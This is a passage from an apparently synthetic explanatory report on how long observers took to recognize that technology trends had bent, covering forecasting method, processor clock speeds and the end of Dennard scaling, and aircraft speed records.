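# How long it took observers to recognize that past technology trends had bent

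## What a bend in a trend is and how its recognition is dated

Many technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades, and the people who build on them plan for that rate to continue. Sometimes the rate changes, and engineers, investors and official forecasters have often needed years to notice. They have also announced changes that did not happen.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, is a clear example. It was long the usual way to compare chips. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011), a study by an expert committee in the United States, puts the break at around 2004, when growth fell from about 100-fold a decade to about 2-fold. Yet in 2005 the chip industry's joint forecast, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2005), still projected 5.2 gigahertz (billion cycles a second)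 for a leading chip that year, 9.3 for 2007 and 73 for 2020. The 2007 edition finally cut long-run growth from 17% a year to about 8%, citing "recent on-chip frequency slowing trends". Some of the best-informed people in the industry thus forecast fast growth after it had ended, and took two more years to withdraw the forecast. Each case below examines how long such recognition took and which signs could have led to it sooner.

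### Trends, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A trend is a steady rate of change in a measured quantity, usually a constant percentage a year. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, because each year's gain is a fixed share of a growing total. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 40% a year reaches 140, then 196, then 274. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the yearly growth rate. That is 2.1 years at 40%, 4.4 years at 17% and 9 years at 8%, so the roadmap's revision from 17% to 8% doubled the doubling time. The new figure for 2020 was 12.4 gigahertz, a sixth of the old one. A lower starting point accounts for a factor of two in that difference, and slower growth for the remaining factor of three.

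Forecasters usually draw exponential trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Constant percentage growth then makes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a sudden change in the rate makes a kink. On an ordinary scale the same change is surprisingly easy to miss. Suppose growth in the example falls from 40% to 20% after year 5:

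| Year | Value | Added that year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 384 | 110 | 40% |
| 5 | 538 | 154 | 40% |
| 6 | 645 | 108 | 20% |
| 7 | 774 | 129 | 20% |
| 8 | 929 | 155 | 20% |
| 9 | 1,115 | 186 | 20% |

By year 8 the quantity is growing by more each year than it ever did at the old rate, and its curve on an ordinary chart is still getting steeper. The only sign of the bend on that chart is a smaller increase in year 6, which could be mistaken for chance. On a logarithmic chart, the slope drops by almost half and stays there.

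Some trends slow gradually, without a kink. An S-curve starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists fitting such curves among the standard ways to judge when a product is nearing maturity. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the percentage growth rate equals the initial rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. A quantity at a tenth of its ceiling therefore grows at nine tenths of its initial rate, a slowdown that is hard to detect in noisy data. At the midpoint the percentage rate has halved, but absolute yearly gains are at their largest.

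Extending any of these lines can mislead, because extrapolation assumes that the future continues the past. The chart does not show the forces behind a trend, and the 2010 National Research Council committee warned that extrapolation becomes harder when those forces change.

### What counts as a bend

A bend is a lasting change in the rate of a trend, upward or downward. Several other things look like one for a while.

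A jump changes the level of a trend but not its growth rate. If an invention doubles performance in a single year and growth then returns to its earlier 40% a year, the line on a logarithmic chart shifts up and continues parallel to its old course. Anyone who averages growth over the three years around the jump gets 58% a year and mistakes the jump for an acceleration.

A fluctuation, unlike a bend, is temporary. US productivity, the output of an hour's work, varies so much from year to year that one bad year was little evidence of a bend. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found the ordinary variation about as large as the lasting shifts of the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. Processor data are much cleaner, and the National Research Council committee had performance figures running several years past the break. In its 2011 study, the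 committee still granted that one could hope the slowdown was an anomaly. Manufacturers' public roadmaps and private conversations with vendors, rather than the performance figures, persuaded its members otherwise.

The way a trend is measured can also change. In October 1999, US statisticians began to count software bought by businesses and government as investment instead of an office expense. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) reports that that month's revisions raised measured average economic growth over the previous two decades, although actual output had not changed. The economist Robert Gordon raised his estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000, partly because of changes in national accounting methods, according to Edge and colleagues.

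The trend in one measure of a technology can also bend while the trend in another continues. Processor clock speed, the number people usually used to judge progress, stalled while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing exponentially. Gordon Moore's "law" was originally about transistors, but the public had come to use the phrase for faster computers too. In 2005 a person could truthfully say that Moore's law still held or that it had just ended, depending on which meaning they used.

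### Three dates for recognition

The recognition lag is the time between a bend and its recognition. People had different evidence and different reasons to act on it, so they recognized a bend at different times. This report therefore gives three dates for each case.

The first warning is the earliest public statement in which someone correctly said that the trend was changing or about to change, and why. The statement must include the reason because someone who predicts the end of a trend every year will eventually be right without having recognized the change. This date still makes people of the time look quicker to recognize the bend than they were, because a historian picks the correct warning out of many wrong ones, which readers at the time could not do. The warning can also come before the bend, which makes the lag negative.

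The first costly decision is the first time someone with money at stake acted on the bend, for example by cancelling a product. Companies tend to have evidence that outsiders lack, since their engineers test the prototypes. In April 2005 the chipmakers Intel and AMD announced dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon. The blog post *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) attributed the move to both companies giving up on getting faster performance from clock rate alone. The roadmap that included 73 gigahertz came out months later. The weakness of this date is that companies drop products for many reasons, so a cancellation counts only if there is some evidence that the bend caused it.

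The forecast revision is the date when the field's standard forecast changed its long-run rate. It is the easiest of the dates to establish and tends to come last. In a December 2006 talk on processor design, Naffziger (2006) said that frequency increases "have leveled off" and went on to ask why, while the industry's roadmap still had the old rate. Part of the delay came from how that rate was chosen. The 17% a year was a target for the speed of the individual transistor, and in 2005 the roadmap applied it to the whole chip. A forecast can also move the wrong way first. The roadmap's forecast for 2007 was 6.7 gigahertz in the 2001 edition (reproduced in Kahng 2002), 9.3 in the 2005 edition and 4.7 in the 2007 edition.

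Observers sometimes revise their estimate of a trend several times, and their recognition of the bend is then best dated as a span of years. Edge and colleagues record that the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth in 1974, in 1977 and again in 1979. The date of the bend itself is often approximate too ("around 2004"), so lags of less than a year or so mean little.

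### Real-time data and hindsight

To judge past observers fairly, we have to start from the data they had. Real-time data are the figures as they stood when a forecaster used them, before later corrections. Croushore and Stark, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used old printed reports to rebuild these figures for the US economy, with one snapshot, or "vintage", for every quarter since late 1965. For example, statisticians first estimated growth in the first quarter of 1977 at an annual rate of 5.2%. The estimate was 7.5% three months later, 8.9% in 1979, and 9.6% after a large revision in late 1980. It had fallen to 5.6% by early 1986 and was 5.0% in 2000. An economist writing in 1981 therefore saw a growth rate almost twice the one published in 2000.

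Revisions also change averages over longer periods, though by less. Growth from 1955 to 1959 was 2.7% a year in the 1995 vintage of the data and 3.2% in the 1999 vintage, some forty years after the event. Technical figures are less affected, since nobody revises the rated speed of an old chip. Quantities that outsiders have to estimate, such as the computing power used to train an AI model, are more like the economic figures.

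Bends look obvious afterwards partly because the data have been corrected, and partly because anyone who draws the chart later can also see the years that followed. Edge and colleagues plot yearly productivity growth as a jagged line with a smooth trend running through it, and the slowdown of the 1970s is easy to see. But their smoothing method, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, calculates each point of the trend using years on both sides of it. The trend value for 1973 depends partly on what happened in 1978, so nobody could have drawn the same line in 1974. The later reader also knows which chart to look at, while an observer in 2004 had dozens of trends to follow and nothing to show which one had just bent.

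### Late recognition and false alarms

An observer can err by recognizing a real bend late, or by announcing or forecasting a bend that does not happen (a false alarm). With the same data and method, reducing one of these errors increases the other.

In the model that Edge and colleagues use for economists' forecasts, forecasters compare each year's growth figure with their estimate of the trend and move the estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap. Suppose the true trend drops permanently by one percentage point. Leaving noise aside, forecasters who use the paper's benchmark fraction of 0.115 need six years to take in half of the drop, while those who use 0.22, the highest value the paper considers, need three. But a higher fraction also makes forecasters react more to accidents. One freak year two points below trend lowers their estimate by 0.44 points with the higher fraction, against 0.23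 with the benchmark. If most bad years are accidents, forecasters who use the higher fraction will often announce slowdowns that haven't happened.

The trade-off holds for a given body of evidence, and observers can do worse than it requires. Coibion (2018) studied real-time estimates of potential output, the amount an economy can produce at normal capacity, from various institutions and for many countries. The estimates responded to temporary shocks, which should not have affected them, and responded too little to lasting ones, so they showed both errors at once. Observers can also reduce both errors if they have evidence besides the series itself, such as a physical limit or a cancelled product.

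How much risk of each error to accept depends on the decision. A chip company that recognizes a bend late has spent years designing for speeds it cannot reach, whereas a government that believes a false alarm may drop a technology just before it becomes cheap. The National Research Council's 2010 committee argued that a forecast is successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. By that standard, forecasters with different clients can be right to differ in how readily they declare a bend.

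### How the choice of cases biases the record

The seven cases are processor clock speeds, aircraft speeds, solar power, US productivity, Moore's law, AI training compute and AI capability measures. They qualify mostly because people left behind dated forecasts and decisions. US productivity isn't a technology, but economists have kept unusually good real-time records of it.

Famous bends are overrepresented in these cases, and a bend often becomes famous because it surprised people. A slowdown that everyone expected attracts little attention and leaves few documents. The recognition lags here are therefore probably longer than those for bends in general. Trends that simply continued are easy to leave out for much the same reason. Solar power and Moore's law correct for this a little, because forecasters kept announcing changes in them that did not arrive on time, but two cases are not enough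 to estimate a rate of false alarms. The seven cases also can't be used to estimate the chance that a given trend will bend in a given year, which would require a list of trends drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

The research literature is less help here than one might expect. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, warn that reviewing only a few studies risks significant bias, so they searched systematically for studies that extrapolate technology trends. They started with 5,498 articles, read 327 in full, and found only 25 that met all their requirements, one of which was that the forecasters had tested their method on data they had held back.

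## Processor clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

Clock speeds rose quickly until the early 2000s because chipmakers kept shrinking transistors, and they could do so without making chips hotter by following a rule from 1974. The rule worked only if the voltage fell each time transistors shrank. Once the voltage could hardly fall any further, faster clocks meant more heat, and within a few years clock speeds had almost stopped rising. Engineers had known about this limitation since 1974, so the case helps show how useful it is to understand a limit in advance.

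### How Dennard's rule worked

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on a small electrode, the gate, lets current flow through the silicon beneath it, and a thin insulating layer keeps the two apart. Each time the switch changes state, the circuit has to charge or discharge a gate, and that takes energy. The power a transistor draws is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second, which goes up with the clock speed.

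Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink such a switch in a 1974 paper, which the National Research Council reprinted in its 2011 study. They multiplied every length in the transistor, and the voltage too, by the same factor. Chipmakers usually shrank lengths by about 30% per generation, a factor of 0.7. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) goes through the algebra for that case:

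1. Capacitance depends on the gate's width times its length, divided by the thickness of the insulator. It falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7 of its old value.
2. The charge to be moved is C × V, which falls to 0.49. The current that moves it falls only to 0.7, so the job takes 0.7 of the time and the transistor can switch 1.43 times as often.
3. Power per transistor is 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of the old value.
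4. The transistor's area is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the old value.

Power and area shrink by the same proportion, so the power per square millimetre doesn't change. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 43% faster and gives off no more heat. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues wrote in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that for thirty years designers had been able to count on such gains to rescue their projects.

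### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at a certain gate voltage, called the threshold. If the supply voltage falls to 0.7 of its old value, the threshold has to fall in proportion, or the supply will barely exceed it and the transistor will be slow. But a transistor still leaks a small current below its threshold. At room temperature, this current shrinks tenfold for each 60 millivolts below the threshold at best, and real transistors needed about 90 millivolts. That figure depends on temperature and hardly at all on size, so shrinking a transistor does not make it turn off more sharply.

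Under Dennard's rule, a chip with a supply of 1.0 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts goes to 0.7 and 0.21 volts in one generation. Because the threshold drops by 90 millivolts, an idle transistor leaks about ten times as much current per unit of width. The next generation multiplies the leakage by another five. Designers could instead leave the threshold at 0.3 volts and lower only the supply, but then the margin that drives the current shrinks from 0.7 volts to 0.4, and most or all of the gain in speed disappears. Current also leaks through the insulator under the gate, and according to Shape of Code this leakage becomes significant once the insulator is less than seven atoms thick.

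Engineers compromised by lowering the voltage more slowly than the dimensions. Dennard (2006) called this practice "generalized scaling" and said it had begun about a decade earlier. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), the microprocessor chapter of the industry roadmap, reported that voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 of its old value per generation, compared with an ideal of 0.7, and that frequency had doubled, compared with an ideal factor of 1.4.

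| Change per generation | Dennard's rule | Historical practice | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The last row assumes that every transistor switches as often per clock tick as before. In practice, designers gave a growing share of each chip to memory, which switches less, so the real increase was smaller but still large. Intel's fastest desktop chips drew about 30 watts in early 2000 and 115 in late 2004. Above that level, cooling became too expensive for an ordinary computer.

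The supply voltage has fallen very little since. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) projected that the supply voltage of a fast processor would fall from 1.1 volts in 2007 to 0.65 in 2022. Five generations of scaling by Dennard's rule would have lowered it to 0.18.

### Dating the bend

In a March 2005 lecture, the Intel engineer Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, listed the clock speeds that processors had reached:

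| Year | Clock speed | Growth a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 100 MHz | |
| 1997 | 400 MHz | 26% |
| 2001 | 2.0 GHz | 50% |
| 2005 | 3.8 GHz | 17% |

The heading over these figures was "Rapid increases in Core Clock Frequencies", which was a reasonable reading of four points spread over fourteen years. Growth averaged 17% a year from 2001 to 2005, but it was fast at first and had nearly stopped by the end. Intel released its first desktop chip above 3 GHz in November 2002 and took two more years to reach 3.8 GHz, a rise of about 11% a year, after which the increases stopped.

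Estimates of when clock speeds stopped following their earlier trend range from 2003 to 2007, mostly because people measured different things. Herb Sutter, a programming expert at Microsoft, plotted Intel's chips by date of introduction and saw a sharp turn around the beginning of 2003, when the increases first became small. Using the last increase instead gives late 2004. The National Research Council chose "around 2004", and Kogge's 2011 university lecture, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, has a separate heading for 2004. Shape of Code dates the halt to 2007, when manufacturers redesigned the gate and its insulator. Server chips also suggest a later date, since IBM released a 4.7 GHz processor in 2007. Dennard's rule in its strict form had ended well before any of these dates, because voltage had been falling more slowly than dimensions since the 1990s.

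The bend looks sharper because clock speeds grew unusually fast just before it. Designers had been getting extra speed from pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into more, shorter steps so that less has to happen in each clock tick. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) attributes the old doubling of clock speed per generation equally to faster transistors and shorter steps, a factor of 1.4 each. The length of a clock tick, measured in the time a simple logic gate takes to drive four copies of itself, fell from about 32 units to between 24 and 26 in a single generation. It could not keep falling, because a clean clock pulse needs at least 6 to 8 units and every extra step uses 2 or 3 for overhead.

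In 2001 the roadmap's design group wrote that clock speeds could not go on doubling with each generation, and it cut its forecast of future growth to about 17% a year, the rate at which transistors themselves were getting faster. So before the bend, the roadmap already included a slowdown from roughly 40% a year to 17%, but not the further drop to almost nothing.

### What people in the industry knew

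In their 1974 paper, Dennard and his colleagues wrote that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", a caveat that would matter thirty years later. They were concerned mainly about memory chips, in which a leaking transistor loses stored data. Transistors then had such high thresholds that leakage hardly mattered in processors. The caveat was correct, but readers couldn't have predicted from it when leakage would become a problem, or even seen a reason to worry about clock speeds.

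Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi came closer in 1995, with guidelines for shrinking transistors over the following decade. They gave a subsection to the threshold voltage, which does not scale, and also discussed leakage through the insulator. They concluded that both problems would stay fairly mild until 2004. That was a good forecast, but 2004 was only the year their guidelines ended, and they did not say that clock speeds would stall afterwards.

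Shekhar Borkar, an engineer at Intel, treated the trend as in danger in his 1999 article *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*. He compared Intel's own processors with what the scaling rules predicted, and asked what would happen if the trends of the time continued. He expected designers to run into limits that included power and leakage. The article is probably the best candidate for the first warning, because it concerned processors, gave the right reasons and came from someone who had the measurements.

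Knowing about the obstacle did not mean that insiders expected clock speeds to stop rising. They did not know whether somebody would find a way around it, and engineers had found ways around many earlier ones. For example, work on materials to replace the leaking insulator began in the mid-1990s, and Intel was selling chips that used one in 2007. It was reasonable for an engineer in 1999 to assume that leakage would be solved too.

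In May 2004 Intel announced that it had cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 desktop chips, and a related server chip, and that it would bring forward its dual-core processors. Two later decisions suggest that it did so because the growth in clock speeds had slowed. That October Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already announced. The dual-core desktop chips it released in 2005 then ran at 3.2 GHz at most, although it already had a 3.8 GHz single-core chip. Intel would probably not have moved customers to slower chips if it had still expected to improve its products mainly by raising clock speeds.

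Programmers heard about it some months later. Sutter's essay *The Free Lunch Is Over* appeared online at the end of 2004 and in print in March 2005. He wrote that for decades, slow programs had become faster without any changes when their owners bought new computers, but that programmers would now have to rewrite them to use several cores at once. He named heat, power consumption and leakage as the causes. In 2026, one reader of the essay commented on the Shape of Code post that Moore's law had died in 2005, because that was when Sutter noticed a problem.

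Academic researchers did not set out a full response until December 2006, when a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a long report on parallel computing. Its premise was that power had become the scarce resource on a chip and that more cores would have to replace faster clocks. By then, Intel's desktop chip with the highest clock speed was two years old.

### The roadmap after the bend

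The industry's own forecast lagged all of these. The 2005 edition came out more than a year after the Tejas decision, yet it raised some of its figures. In July 2005 Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, described the draft as "significantly more aggressive than previous versions on several key scaling parameters", according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). Most of the increase in projected clock speed came from one change. In 2001 the design group had assumed that a clock tick could not get shorter than 16 of the gate-delay units described above, and in 2005 it lowered that limit to 12 for projections from 2007 onward. That alone raised the projected speeds for those years by a third, and the 2007 figure rose by 38% in total.

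ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected that clock speeds would rise 17% a year from 2007 onward, on the single assumption that transistor delay would fall 14.7% a year. In the same edition's chapter on microprocessors, the design group wrote that the power limits of chip packages could not go on supporting such voltages and frequencies. It calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed those limits almost fourfold by 2020. This was a good reason to disbelieve the *Executive Summary*'s projection of 73 GHz, but the projection did not reflect it.

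The high projection may have made the power problem worse. The engineers who planned future transistors treated the clock-speed trend as a requirement. To meet it, they specified very fast transistors with very thin insulators, which leak the most. The 2005 chapter itself describes this effect. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013), by Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who co-chaired the design group, describes the reverse effect after 2007. Kahng reports that the lower clock-speed target allowed the transistor planners to cut their own goal from 17% a year to 13%, which made leakage easier to control.

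In 2007 the design group changed its model to "recognize the additional limitation from maximum allowable power dissipation". It set the clock at 4.7 GHz for that year and allowed it to rise by a factor of at most 1.25 per three-year generation, or just under 8% a year. To keep power flat as frequency rose, the group assumed that designers would reduce the share of the chip that switches in each clock cycle by about 5% every year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic". The documents also give different power limits: 200 watts a chip in the 2007 summary, about 120 in the 2009 ITRS chapter and 130 in Kahng's account.

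ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) still gives the same figures, 4.7 GHz and 1.25 times per generation. But according to Kahng, while the group was preparing that edition, the transistor engineers found that leakage ruled out even 13% growth a year. He gave 4% a year as the likely growth rate for clock speeds from 2013 on.

Starting each rate from 4.7 GHz in 2007 and compounding it for fifteen years gives:

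| Source of the rate | Growth a year | Clock speed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 edition | 17.2% | 51 GHz |
| 2007 edition | 8% | 15 GHz |
| Kahng, for 2013 onward | 4% | 8.5 GHz |
| Fastest desktop chips on sale | 1.4% | 5.8 GHz |

The 4.7 GHz starting point was fair, since IBM was selling a chip at that speed. The comparison in the last row favors the roadmap, because Intel's Core i9-13900K, the chip that reached 5.8 GHz in 2022, does so only in short bursts and on one or two of its cores. Even so, the forecast is nearly nine times the actual speed at the 2005 rate, 2.6 times at the 2007 rate and almost 1.5 times at the 4% rate. A forecast of no growth after 2007 would have been closer than all three, at 19% too low.

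### Whether the figures were forecasts

Defenders of the roadmap can argue that its figures were goals, not predictions, meant to tell suppliers and researchers what the industry would need, so a missed goal was not a forecasting error. This view has good support. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who helped write the 2001 edition, described it as a consensus on the industry's "R&D needs". The roadmap marked in red the requirements that nobody knew how to meet, which is where the phrase "red brick wall" comes from. Kahng (2010), in *The Technology Roadmap*, a lecture for students, lists "predict vs. require" among the document's contradictions.

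Sebastian Nickel, a researcher who compared the editions in 2013, emailed a number of people in the industry to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to foresee the breakdown or their writers had set ambitious targets until they had to admit defeat. Most of those who answered explained the physics instead. Only Dennard addressed the question. He would not choose between "wishful thinking" and "hard facts", and remarked that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game.

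Kahng answers more directly in a footnote from the same year, writing that by 2007 the frequencies of actual products were "already visibly flattening". The group still rejected a no-growth model because it felt that such a model would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed. Government agencies and industry consortia used the roadmap to choose what research to pay for, so a flat projection could have reduced the field's funding. At least some members therefore knew when they published that the 8% figure was higher than they would have guessed.

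The defence holds for the 2007 edition but is much weaker for the earlier ones. The foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" over 15 years. Until the bend, the figures also worked as forecasts. The 1999 edition gave 2.1 GHz for processors in 2001, a speed manufacturers were reaching that year according to Design & Reuse (2001), a trade news site. The 2001 edition gave 1.7 GHz for the same year, below the 2.0 GHz that Intel reached. Even if these figures were goals, the industry met them on time or early, so outsiders had good reason to plan by them.

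The 2005 edition's figure of 5.2 GHz for 2005 is even harder to defend as a goal, because the edition came out that same year, when the fastest Intel chip ran at 3.8 GHz. The figure was almost unchanged from the 2001 edition, and the likeliest explanation is that the group recalculated its model without checking the result against chips on sale. The 2007 cut also suggests that the figures were at least partly forecasts. One of the two reasons the group gave for it was that clock speeds had recently been slowing, which would not have required correcting a pure goal.

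The roadmap was both a forecast and a target, and readers could not tell which they were looking at. This makes it an imperfect guide to when people recognized the slowdown. Members of the design group could see clock speeds flattening by 2007 and perhaps earlier, but the published rate stayed too high for years afterwards.

### The three dates and the indicator that led

| Kind of recognition | Date | Lag from 2004 |
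|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1999, Borkar on power and leakage | 5 years early |
| First costly decision | May 2004, Intel drops Tejas | less than a year |
| Forecast revision | 2007, roadmap cuts 17% a year to 8% | 3 years |

Dating the bend to 2003 instead of 2004 adds a year to each lag. The forecast revision could also be dated later than 2007, because the new rate was still several times too high. The date of the first warning is the least certain of the three. If the 1995 guidelines count as a warning, it came nine years before the bend, but if a warning must say explicitly that clock speeds would stop rising, there may not have been one before 2004.

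Supply voltage and power density left their expected trends before clock speeds did. Voltage had been falling more slowly than Dennard's rule required since the 1990s, and every generation that fell short made chips hotter. Manufacturers print a chip's voltage and power on its data sheet. Voltage alone would have been a poor warning, because clock speeds kept rising for about a decade after it began to lag. Power was more useful because it was approaching a limit. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 30 watts to 115 in under five years, doubling about every two and a half years, so a person who thought in 2000 that buyers would not pay to cool much more than 120 watts could have worked out that the trend could last only until about 2005. This estimate would have been rough, since the limit was partly a guess about customers, but much better than any estimate based on clock speeds. When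 Intel cancelled Tejas, its fastest desktop chip ran at 3.4 GHz, and the company set two more records, at 3.6 and 3.8 GHz, before the end of that year.

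## Aircraft speeds after the 1960s

The world speed record for aircraft rose for about sixty years, from roughly 40 mph in the Wright brothers' day to 2,070 mph in 1965. It has risen only once since, by 6% in 1976. Engineers knew how to build faster aircraft and built a few, but governments and airlines decided the extra speed was not worth the price. For more than twenty years, official forecasters expected them to reverse that decision.

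### Sixty years of records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers the official record from 1903 to 1976 for piloted aircraft that take off under their own power. The table lists some of the record-holding aircraft, starting with a Wright flight that predates official records.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (mph) | Growth a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 38 | |
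| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | 127 | 16% |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | 267 | 8% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | 441 | 5% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 606 | 3% |
| 1955 | F-100C | 822 | 3% |
| 1965 | YF-12A | 2,070 | 10% |
| 1976 | SR-71 | 2,193 | 0.5% |

The speed record doubled about every ten years on average up to 1965, but growth slowed for a long period in the middle. Propeller aircraft were approaching their limits in the 1930s, and the record did not double between 1934 and 1955. Then jet engines became powerful enough to push aircraft well past the speed of sound, and growth rose to 10% a year, the fastest since before the First World War.

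AI Impacts measures the same acceleration in miles per hour and finds that the record rose 16 mph a year up to 1955 and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The change looks bigger in these units than in percentage terms. Part of the increase came from a single flight in March 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, added 310 mph to the record, equal to nineteen years of progress at the old rate. Excluding that flight, the record grew about 103 mph a year, or 7%, from 1956 to 1965.

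Even so, the trend was steeper in its last decade than it had been for a generation, much as clock speeds grew unusually fast just before they stalled. An observer in 1965 who looked at recent data would have concluded that progress was speeding up. Here is what several rates would have predicted for July 1976, when the SR-71 set its record:

| Rate projected from 1965 | Record in 1976 (mph) |
|---|---|
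| 10% a year, as in 1955–65 | 6,000 |
| Doubling every decade | 4,500 |
| 129 mph a year | 3,500 |
| 16 mph a year | 2,250 |
| Actual record | 2,193 |

The slowest rate did best, but nobody in 1965 had a reason to choose it. The actual figure also overstates progress in the 1970s. The SR-71 first flew in December 1964 and was a close relative of the YF-12A, so the 1976 record reflects what engineers could do in the early 1960s. FEE's *Innovation for commercial flight has died off* (2016) notes that the record still stood forty years later. Because a record can't fall, a halt shows up only as a lengthening gap between records. The longest earlier gap in peacetime was about four and a half years, so nobody could have read much into this one before 1970.

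Rocket-powered research aircraft went faster, but they did not qualify for the official record because a bomber carried them up and released them. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, Milburn Apt flew one of them, the X-2, to nearly 2,100 mph in September 1956 and died when it went out of control. He had briefly flown faster than the official record of 1965. Another, the X-15, reached 4,520 mph in 1967.

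### Airliners stopped first

The record was the headline measure of aircraft speed, and it stopped rising later than the speeds of the aircraft that people used.

Apart from Concorde, airliners stopped getting faster in the 1950s. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* traces their cruising speeds from the Ford Tri-Motor of the 1920s to the DC-3, which was twice as fast, and the last big piston airliners, which were nearly twice as fast again. The Comet, the first jet airliner, was almost 50% faster still and passed 500 mph. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, was somewhat faster, and airliners have cruised at about its speed ever since. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, more than doubled the speed of air travel when it entered service in 1976 (Atcliffe, 2016). Only two airlines flew it, carrying very few passengers, and they retired it in 2003.

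The top speeds of fighters stopped rising around 1960. The F-100 broke the sound barrier in level flight in 1953. In 1956, the F-104, which flew at more than twice the speed of sound (Mach 2, or about 1,320 mph at high altitude), was in production, and the US Air Force was paying for a fighter designed for Mach 3.7. Later fighters have generally stayed below Mach 2.5, while their designers worked on agility and electronics.

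It makes sense that the speed record, the headline measure, was the last to reflect the problem of cost. Setting a record takes only one aircraft and someone willing to pay for the flight, whereas an airliner has to make hundreds of flights a year at fares that cover the fuel.

### What the extra speed cost

An aircraft that flies faster than sound makes shock waves, which carry away energy much as a bow wave slows a ship. Engineers measure the damage with the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, the weight an aircraft can hold up for each pound of drag. For a jet in steady cruise, the distance it can fly is

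R = (V / c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

where V is speed, c is the fuel its engines burn per hour for each pound of thrust, and W₁ and W₂ are its weights at the start and end of the cruise. Speed helps, because the aircraft covers more ground for each hour of holding itself up. A large subsonic airliner of 1970 had an L/D of about 17 at Mach 0.85, and Concorde about 7.5 at Mach 2. Multiplying speed by L/D gives 14 for the first and 15 for the second, so Concorde's speed made up for its drag. Its engines did not keep pace. They burned roughly twice as much fuel per pound of thrust as the new large-fan engines on the Boeing 747, and so Concorde needed about twice as much fuel to carry a given weight a given distance.

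This comparison had looked much better for fast aircraft a few years earlier, before large-fan engines arrived. Cockburn (1968) reported in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that transport efficiency hardly changed above high subsonic speeds and had peaks around Mach 0.8 and Mach 3, so Mach 3 was a sensible target on that evidence.

Heat was the next obstacle. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop against its nose warms to T × (1 + 0.2 M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At high altitude, where the air is about −57°C, it reaches 117°C at Mach 2 and 333°C at Mach 3. Ordinary aluminium alloys can withstand 117°C but not 333°C, which is the main reason Concorde's designers stopped near Mach 2. Lockheed built the SR-71 from titanium, which was hard to work with. Early on, a drill bit wore out after seventeen holes, and panels welded in summer fell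 apart because the city put more chlorine in the tap water that workers used to wash them.

The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom. The chairman of American Airlines pointed out that one supersonic flight leaving New York for California at midnight would wake ten million people. US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left only the ocean routes.

Meanwhile, each increase in speed saved passengers less time. An Atlantic crossing of 3,500 miles takes almost 12 hours at 300 mph and almost 6 at 600 mph, so jets saved nearly 6 hours. Doubling the speed again would save only about 3 more.

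### Three cancellations

The B-70 was planned as an American bomber that would fly at Mach 3 all the way to its target. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, rejected the first designs for a supersonic replacement for the B-52 because they weighed up to 750,000 pounds. Then Alfred Eggers and Clarence Syvertson, researchers at the government's aeronautics agency, worked out how to trap a shock wave under the wing so that it added lift. The agency's director, Hugh Dryden, told Congress in early 1958 that a bomber that flew supersonic all the way would not be much harder to build than one that did so only near the target.

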